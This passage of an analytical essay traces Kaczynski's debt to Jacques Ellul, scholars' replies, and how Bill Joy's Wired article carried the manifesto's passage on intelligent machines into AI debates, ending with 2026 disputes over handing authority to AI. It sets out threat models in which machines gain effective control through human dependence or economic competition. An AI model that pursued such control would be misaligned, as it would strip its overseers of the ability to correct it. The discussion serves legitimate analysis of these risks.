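Fleming noted in 2024 that there was little scholarly literature on Kaczynski's ideology, and Ellul scholars seem to have added little to it. The most direct response to Kaczynski from an Ellul scholar is *The Skeleton Key*, Jacob Van Vleet's introduction to his book *Dialectical Theology and Jacques Ellul* (2014). Van Vleet argues that Kaczynski read only half of Ellul. Ellul compared his work to the two rails of a train track, one of them theological, and he wrote his books in pairs. The counterpart of *The Technological Society* is *The Meaning of the City*, a study of cities in the Bible. Van Vleet writes that the FBI found several of Ellul's books in the cabin but none of the theology. He argues that anyone who reads Ellul as narrowly as Kaczynski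 did will mistake him for a fatalist calling for the overthrow of "the system".

The religious reading of Ellul predates Kaczynski's arrest, so Ellul's admirers did not invent it to protect him afterward. In 1984, Christianity Today's *Jacques Ellul* described the larger purpose of his criticism as calling people away from "petty gods", such as efficiency, to the God who sets them free. But Van Vleet's account doesn't fit the letter, in which Kaczynski complained that Ellul was not calling for the overthrow of technology. Van Vleet also admits that Lewis Mumford called Ellul's work fatalistic and the philosopher Andrew Feenberg called it deterministic, and that anyone who reads only the books on technology will probably agree with them. If Kaczynski did misread Ellul in this way, some well-qualified scholars made the same mistake.

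The Ellul Forum, the journal of the International Jacques Ellul Society, marked Ellul's centenary with *Legacy & Promise* (2012). In it, Chastenet wrote that Ellul's thought cannot be reduced to Luddism and warned young people against both technophilia and technophobia. Geri Forsberg, who teaches English at Western Washington University, answered scholars who dismiss Ellul as a pessimistic determinist, and neither she nor Chastenet mentioned Kaczynski.

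Hill published *The Unabomber's Favorite Philosopher (and Mine)* (2012) the same year on his blog, The Question Concerning Technology. The Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes climate science, had just put Kaczynski's face on billboards in Chicago to mock people who believe in global warming. Hill said that Kaczynski had "egregiously" misused Ellul. He noted that Kaczynski ignored Ellul's religion and tried to overthrow technology by force, while Ellul insisted that he was only diagnosing the problem. Ellul also thought there was always room for hope, even if it took a miracle. Hill is right about the difference between the two men, but trying to solve a problem Ellul diagnosed is not in itself a misuse of his work, so the fault must lie in the solution Kaczynski chose.

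Hayward wrote after Kaczynski's death in June 2023. In the excerpt Mosaic published, he argued that the manifesto lacks any moral ground that would rule out violence, and that religion gave Ellul a way to put technology in perspective. The contrast is reasonable, but Hayward gets Ellul's history wrong. He says that Ellul had become an evangelical Christian by the 1970s and largely discarded his early concern with technology. Ellul was a Christian long before he wrote *The Technological Society*, and the Ellul Forum has published a theological article that he most likely wrote in 1936. He also kept writing about technology, publishing *The Technological System* in 1977 and *The Technological Bluff* in 1988.

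The earliest of these replies was *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996), which the anarchist David Watson wrote for Fifth Estate under the pseudonym T. Fulano. Kaczynski was then awaiting trial, and Watson did not presume that he was guilty. Watson shared much of the manifesto's alarm about industrialism. He was not defending Ellul, though a passage from *The Technological Society* about the worship of technique accompanied the article. He also reported the writer Kirkpatrick Sale's complaint, made in *The Nation* in September 1995, months before the arrest, that the manifesto failed to cite critics of technology such as Mumford and Ellul.

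Watson used Ellul against Kaczynski. Kaczynski claimed that he had to kill people to get his message before the public, and Watson compared this to Ellul's remark in *Propaganda* that only propaganda can respond effectively to propaganda. But Ellul had added that one's own propaganda affects the personality in exactly the same way as the enemy's, so using it to fight manipulation leaves more people manipulated.

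Watson also objected to seeking collapse. The manifesto warns that people will one day depend on machines so completely that turning them off would amount to suicide. Watson replied that they already do, so the bomber was recommending the suicide he warned against. He expected that a campaign for collapse would make frightened people turn to the state, and he thought only majorities could bring about the change needed. Unlike the appeals to Ellul's theology, this argument carries weight with readers who do not share his faith.

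### A way out without the theology

If Ellul's theology offers the only escape from technique, an unbeliever like Kaczynski had some reason to look for another. Ellul's life suggests there were practical things to do. In 1973 he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau founded a committee to oppose the French state's plans for large-scale tourism on the Aquitaine coast. When planners in the 1950s wanted to send water from the Loire valley to Paris, he said it would be better to let Paris go thirsty so that it stopped growing. In a 1935 manifesto, he and Charbonneau proposed that machines should take over repetitive work, with safeguards to keep the profits from going to capitalists.

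These were attempts to refuse or redirect particular techniques, which even Kaczynski agreed people can do, and they had mixed results. Ellul opposed the Chevril dam in the Alps, but the state built it, flooding the village of Tignes and displacing its 500 inhabitants. A think tank that he and Charbonneau set up for the French ecological movement failed.

It is harder to see how such efforts could change the direction of the whole. Hill observes that Ellul's definition of technique includes human beings, and that technique would lose its vitality without their assent. But Ellul explained why they are unlikely to withdraw it. According to *Technique and Control*, a recent guide to his sociology, he thought that education, propaganda and entertainment fit people to the system. He believed that people could resist propaganda only once they knew how vulnerable they were to it, but that they were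 often unaware of its influence. His sociology doesn't explain how enough of them would come to recognize their vulnerability.

Forsberg answers that Jesus gives believers "a unique vantage point outside the system". Clifford Christians, then the editor of The Ellul Forum, praised Ellul for refusing all compromises within history and for protecting "the clear otherness of the solution", though he thought Ellul had followed the Swiss theologian Karl Barth too uncritically. Arthur Boers, who teaches at a seminary in Toronto, described seeing that every organisation ultimately serves its own survival and spread, whatever the harm to others. This is very close to Kaczynski's account of self-propagating systems, but Boers concluded that prayer and worship are crucial.

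A reader without religion can therefore learn from Ellul why to resist a particular technique and how to stop revering technique in general, but not how to change the course of a civilisation. Kaczynski was right to see this gap, but he was less accurate about technique's autonomy. Ellul made a forecast and allowed that people who became aware of the danger might prove it wrong, whereas Kaczynski's foreword treats autonomy as a principle that rules out that possibility.

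### Ellul's responsibility

Ellul influenced Kaczynski's theory, but that does not make him responsible for the bombings. Ellul had rejected violence in print years before the first bomb. Kaczynski also knew that Ellul did not want a revolution against technology, because he had written to Ellul to object. Even someone convinced that industrial society should collapse would need a further argument to justify killing individuals, and Ellul never made one.

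Hill, who admires Ellul, says that his books contain few qualifications and that he never doubted his own argument. Langdon Winner, one of his staunchest defenders, called *The Technological Society* "a wholesale catalog of assertions and illustrations". Ellul described the danger in sweeping terms and declined to suggest a remedy, which left his readers to find their own. Most of those who wrote about reading him found peaceful ones. Daniel Cérézuelle read *The Technological Society* at seventeen, studied the philosophy of technology and became secretary of the committee defending the Aquitaine coast. Mark Baker, a theologian, picked up *Violence* in 1982, days after Salvadoran refugees in Honduras had told him about massacres of civilians. He already felt that he was a pacifist, and the book gave him arguments for pacifism.

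## How Bill Joy brought the manifesto into debates about AI

Kaczynski's ideas reached the computer industry through three paragraphs about intelligent machines in his manifesto. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who looks forward to people merging with machines, quoted them in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found them there and quoted them in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy concluded that people should agree to give up the most dangerous technologies, which Kaczynski believed they could not do.

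### The passage on intelligent machines

In paragraph 171 of the manifesto, Kaczynski, writing as FC, supposed that industrial society survives for several more decades and asked what it would be like. In paragraph 172 he also supposed that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people can. Nobody would then need to work, and either the machines would make all their own decisions or people would keep control of them.

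Kaczynski thought nobody could predict the results if machines made all the decisions. He expected readers to object that the human race would never be foolish enough to hand over all its power. He replied in paragraph 173 that people could drift into dependence on machines without choosing to hand over power and without machines seizing it. As society's problems grow more complex and machines grow more intelligent, he argued, people will let machines make more decisions because this brings better results. Eventually the decisions that keep the system running will be too complex for humans to make. The machines will then be in effective control, because people will depend on them so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".

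The reasoning has the same form as his example of the car, which people bought freely until they could not manage without it. But depending on machines does not necessarily mean obeying them, just as a hospital depends on its electricity supply without taking orders from it. Kaczynski's argument also requires people to lose the ability to judge the machines' decisions, which is different from losing the ability to make them. A chess player who could never have found a computer's move can still see who won the game. Judging is harder in politics or economics, where results take years to appear and people disagree about which results are good. Kaczynski did not argue that people would lose this ability, and wrote only that the human race "might easily" drift in this way.

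In paragraph 174, Kaczynski supposes that people keep control. An ordinary man may still run his own car or computer, but a tiny elite will run the large systems and will no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" might look after everybody, supply wholesome hobbies and treat anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought life would then be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people not to need the power process. The engineered people might be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals.

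Kaczynski also considered what would happen if computer scientists failed to develop artificial intelligence. Machines would still take over the simpler tasks, he thought, leaving a growing surplus of less able workers, while employers demanded ever more training and docility from the rest. Or people might keep busy shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables. In paragraph 177 he admitted that he had not covered every possibility but could think of no plausible outcome that was more palatable.

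The drift into dependence is closest to Ellul. It combines his claim that people adopt whichever method measurably works best with his claim that many small improvements add up to a result nobody planned. The engineering of people to fit the system also parallels Ellul's chapter "Human Techniques". Kaczynski added the machines that surpass people at everything, the elite with no use for the masses, and the power process.

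The elite is hard to reconcile with Ellul's thesis that technology is autonomous. If a few people can choose between killing everyone else and caring for them, then somebody is directing technology. Kaczynski wrote that a tiny elite controls the large systems today, although in paragraph 119 he had said that technical necessity guides the system whatever its rulers believe. He could have answered that an elite may rule other people without being able to change the course of technology, but he did not.

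Others had imagined machines taking control long before Kaczynski. In a 1951 lecture, the British mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect this at some stage, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Pessimists Archive's *The Unabomber Was an AI Doomer Obviously*, a newsletter article published after Kaczynski's death in 2023, suggests that Kaczynski may have borrowed the comparison with domestic animals from an essay Butler wrote in 1863. Kaczynski mentioned Butler in his later foreword, but that does not show that he had read Butler by 1995.

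### Joy's use of the passage

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described how he came across the passage. In the autumn of 1998 he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after a technology conference, and Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. The three paragraphs appeared in it under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge", and readers had to turn the page to learn who had written them. Joy likewise quoted the passage in his article before naming its author. He also handed the book to friends and watched how they reacted when they found out.

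Kurzweil had foreseen some discomfort, and in his book he argues with an imaginary reader named Molly, who dislikes having Kaczynski "as a spokesperson" and thinks that terrorism discredits the ideas it publicises. Kurzweil replies that people may also conclude that a man who went to such extremes must feel strongly, and that a more moderate version of his views could be legitimate.

Joy wrote that he was no apologist for Kaczynski. One of the bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy had felt he could easily be the next target. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and "criminally insane". In a note, he agreed with Gelernter, who said he would have told the newspapers not to publish the manifesto. But Joy thought that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer his argument, and he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". The quotation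 ends with paragraph 174, so readers of *Wired* did not see paragraph 179, where Kaczynski wrote that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system".

Joy interpreted the passage as a warning about unintended consequences. He compared it to the overuse of antibiotics, which produced resistant bacteria, and the use of DDT, which produced resistant mosquitoes. Kaczynski's argument was slightly different. Overusing antibiotics makes them less effective, whereas in Kaczynski's scenario people keep giving machines decisions to make because the machines keep producing the better results people wanted. A society that tested every machine for harmful side effects could still gradually become dependent on machines.

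Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, told him that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to it. Hillis seemed at peace with this prospect, but Kaczynski expected people to lose control in this way, through gradual changes that they got used to.

Joy also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reached a similar conclusion by reasoning about competition. Moravec recalled that northern mammals wiped out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years of North and South America joining. In a completely free market, he argued, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. He thought governments could delay this by taxing the robots' output. Moravec's argument resembles Kaczynski's later theory of self-propagating systems more than it resembles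 the manifesto passage Joy had quoted.

### Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics

Joy himself feared that new technologies would copy themselves. He grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because engineered organisms, molecule-sized machines and intelligent robots might all reproduce. "A bomb is blown up only once," he wrote, "but one bot can become many". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he thought knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies. A molecular biologist might release an artificial plague, or tiny replicating machines might escape from a laboratory and destroy the living world. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this might be enough for a robot with human intelligence.

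Joy feared "extreme individuals" with too much power, and he remarked that everyone was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski, by contrast, complained in paragraph 197 of the manifesto that individuals and small groups have far too little power, because large organisations have taken it. Joy's remedy would have given some of those organisations more power, since they would have had to inspect laboratories.

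Joy does not mention Ellul. He writes that technological progress "can take on a life of its own", and he quotes Thoreau's line that we do not ride on the railroad but it rides on us. Both remarks resemble Ellul's idea that technique is autonomous, but Joy could easily have arrived at them without him. The three paragraphs he quotes from the manifesto do not name Ellul either, so a reader of *Wired* could encounter an argument that owed much to Ellul without seeing his name.

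### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Joy considered and rejected two ways to avoid the dangers of new technology. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. Defensive shields, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the planet, could harm the life they were supposed to protect. He thought the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge and no longer developing technologies that are too dangerous.

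Joy's main precedent for relinquishment was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries, which was followed by the international conventions of 1972 and 1993 against biological and chemical weapons. He admitted that relinquishment would be harder to verify in mainly commercial industries. Inspectors would need unprecedented access to private companies, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations.

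In paragraph 2 of the manifesto, Kaczynski denied that anyone could reform the system, but in paragraph 180 he wrote that technological progress "can be stopped". He meant that a revolution could stop all of it, if possible in every industrial country at about the same time. Joy's proposal depends on people being able to give up the dangerous technologies and keep the others, which Kaczynski thought they could not do.

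The history of biological weapons gives each of them some support. The United States gave up a technology that its rivals might have kept, and it did so without a revolution. But these weapons had little commercial value, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention while secretly continuing to develop them.

Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy that October in *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real and often defended Joy against people who thought such technologies impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about how much technology to relinquish. Kaczynski wanted to renounce all technology, and Joy wanted to give up whole fields of it. Kurzweil thought both were unworkable. Abandoning a field would be economic suicide, he argued, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on it. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment,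 such as a ban on molecular machines that can reproduce in the natural environment.

In the same article Kurzweil quoted the manifesto again, this time attributing the words to "one observer" before naming Kaczynski. He chose paragraph 121, the argument from medicine, and said that Kaczynski was right about how deeply technology's benefits and risks are entangled, but wrong about which are greater. This passage is the closest to Ellul of all those that Joy and Kurzweil quoted. It also counts against Kurzweil's own proposal for a fine-grained ban, which works only where people can separate the dangerous part of a technology from the rest.

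Kurzweil later put his view more strongly. Kurzweil Library's *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (2003) quotes him as saying that these technologies "cannot be stopped" and that the task is to develop defences faster than the dangers grow. He came close to Kaczynski's belief that nobody can steer technology selectively, but he drew the opposite conclusion.

The philosopher Max More also thought Joy was asking for the impossible. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, he pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He asked how they could then stop every company and hidden group from working on the new technologies. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" that would become a dystopia if anyone enforced it. In the manifesto, Kaczynski had rejected reform on similar grounds.

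John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, rejected the assumption that technology advances by itself. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) accused Joy of "tunnel vision" that left people out. In the 1950s, they recalled, enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear generator in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbours and arms treaties then greatly slowed nuclear power. Only a year before Joy wrote, genetically modified crops had seemed unstoppable, but then consumers boycotted them and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds. Brown and Duguid thought warnings like Joy's could prompt people to act and so help prevent the predicted outcomes.

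These examples are good evidence against a strict version of autonomy, whether Ellul's or Kaczynski's, but weaker evidence against drift. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl frightened people, and shoppers could refuse modified food because they had other food to buy. Drift involves no accident, and by its last stage people have no alternative. Brown and Duguid also reassured readers that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the language or learning ability of a five-year-old. That was reasonable in 2000, but today's AI systems have made it obsolete.

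### Joy as Kaczynski's witness

In the foreword to *Technological Slavery*, Kaczynski cited Joy as evidence that his prediction of certain disaster was "not an eccentric opinion". He listed Joy with Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, and Richard Posner, a conservative American judge, and said none of them was at all radical. He added that Joy and Rees had devoted their lives to technology and would hardly fear it without good reason. He cited Ellul and Mumford on the loss of human dignity, as distinct from physical disaster.

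Joy's support for Kaczynski's case is weaker than Kaczynski made it appear. Joy was not an independent source, since he had written that the passage that troubled him most in Kurzweil's book was Kaczynski's. He also did not think disaster was certain. He wrote that whether people would survive their technologies was "not yet decided", and his proposal assumed that they could still change course.

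The publisher, Feral House, treated Joy's words more carelessly. In a note at the front of the book, it wrote that Joy and Kurzweil had "expressed their regard" for Kaczynski's writing, and quoted Joy as proof. It cut the sentence in which Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, without marking the omission. It also replaced "this single passage" with "Kaczynski's writing", so Joy seems to approve of far more than he did. Kaczynski wrote in the same book that he had no control over how anyone promoted it.

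### Kaczynski's name in 2025 and 2026

Kaczynski is useful to people who want to discredit concern about AI. The title of the 2023 Pessimists Archive article connects him to that concern with the word "doomer", a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The article grants that he identified some real problems, but calls it dangerous to take his views on AI seriously, because halting technology is almost never the answer. One reader commented that the ravings of a deranged man are negligible evidence for or against the dangers of AI. Another pointed out that a pause in AI would still allow progress in fusion reactors and organ printing. The second comment repeats the difference between Joy and Kaczynski, which the article does not mention.

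The subject became more urgent in April 2026, after a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that supporters of the technology industry in Silicon Valley and the White House blamed AI's critics for creating a climate of fear. Tech Policy Press' *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* links the attack to Kaczynski, treating both as cases in which fear of the end times led to violence. The comparison is loose. An online account in the suspect's name had discussed human extinction, but calmer talk about extinction would not have answered Kaczynski's main complaint in 1995, which was that the system might survive and leave people without freedom or dignity.

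Researchers on extremism have been more careful to separate Kaczynski's argument from his violence. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, Jordyn Abrams calls him the "ideological forefather" of modern anti-technology extremism and says AI is its new focus. She also accepts that many grievances about technology are legitimate. The core argument she attributes to him includes Ellul's thesis of autonomy, which now circulates largely under Kaczynski's name.

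AI's promoters may also contribute to anti-tech extremism. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reported that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Kaczynski's own move from seeing technology as autonomous to calling for the collapse of the technological system shows how this might happen.

Some writers condemn the bombings but think Kaczynski foresaw something. Murdock (2025), in *Was He Right?*, a post on a personal blog, said that Kaczynski "wasn't wrong about everything". Singularity Weblog's *Did the Unabomber See the Singularity Coming?* asks whether he was among the first thinkers to take the risks of AI seriously. Turing's lecture shows that he was not, but Kaczynski's account of how people might lose control without noticing is more detailed than most early warnings. Among people who think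 AI cannot be stopped, Kurzweil is still the best-known person to have quoted Kaczynski with partial approval.

AI company leaders disputed a similar question in November 2026, though the comparison with Kaczynski is this report's own. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both spoke against a handover. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported for Newsweek that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will. He distinguished AI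 that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. The drift Kaczynski described consists of tasks like these, which people hand over one at a time because machines do them better, so refusing to let AI govern would not be enough to prevent it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar outcome, in which nobody understands finance, politics or science any more. But Amodei has also said, according to Mills, that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions than AI would. Kaczynski's prediction fails if enough people make that choice and keep to it.
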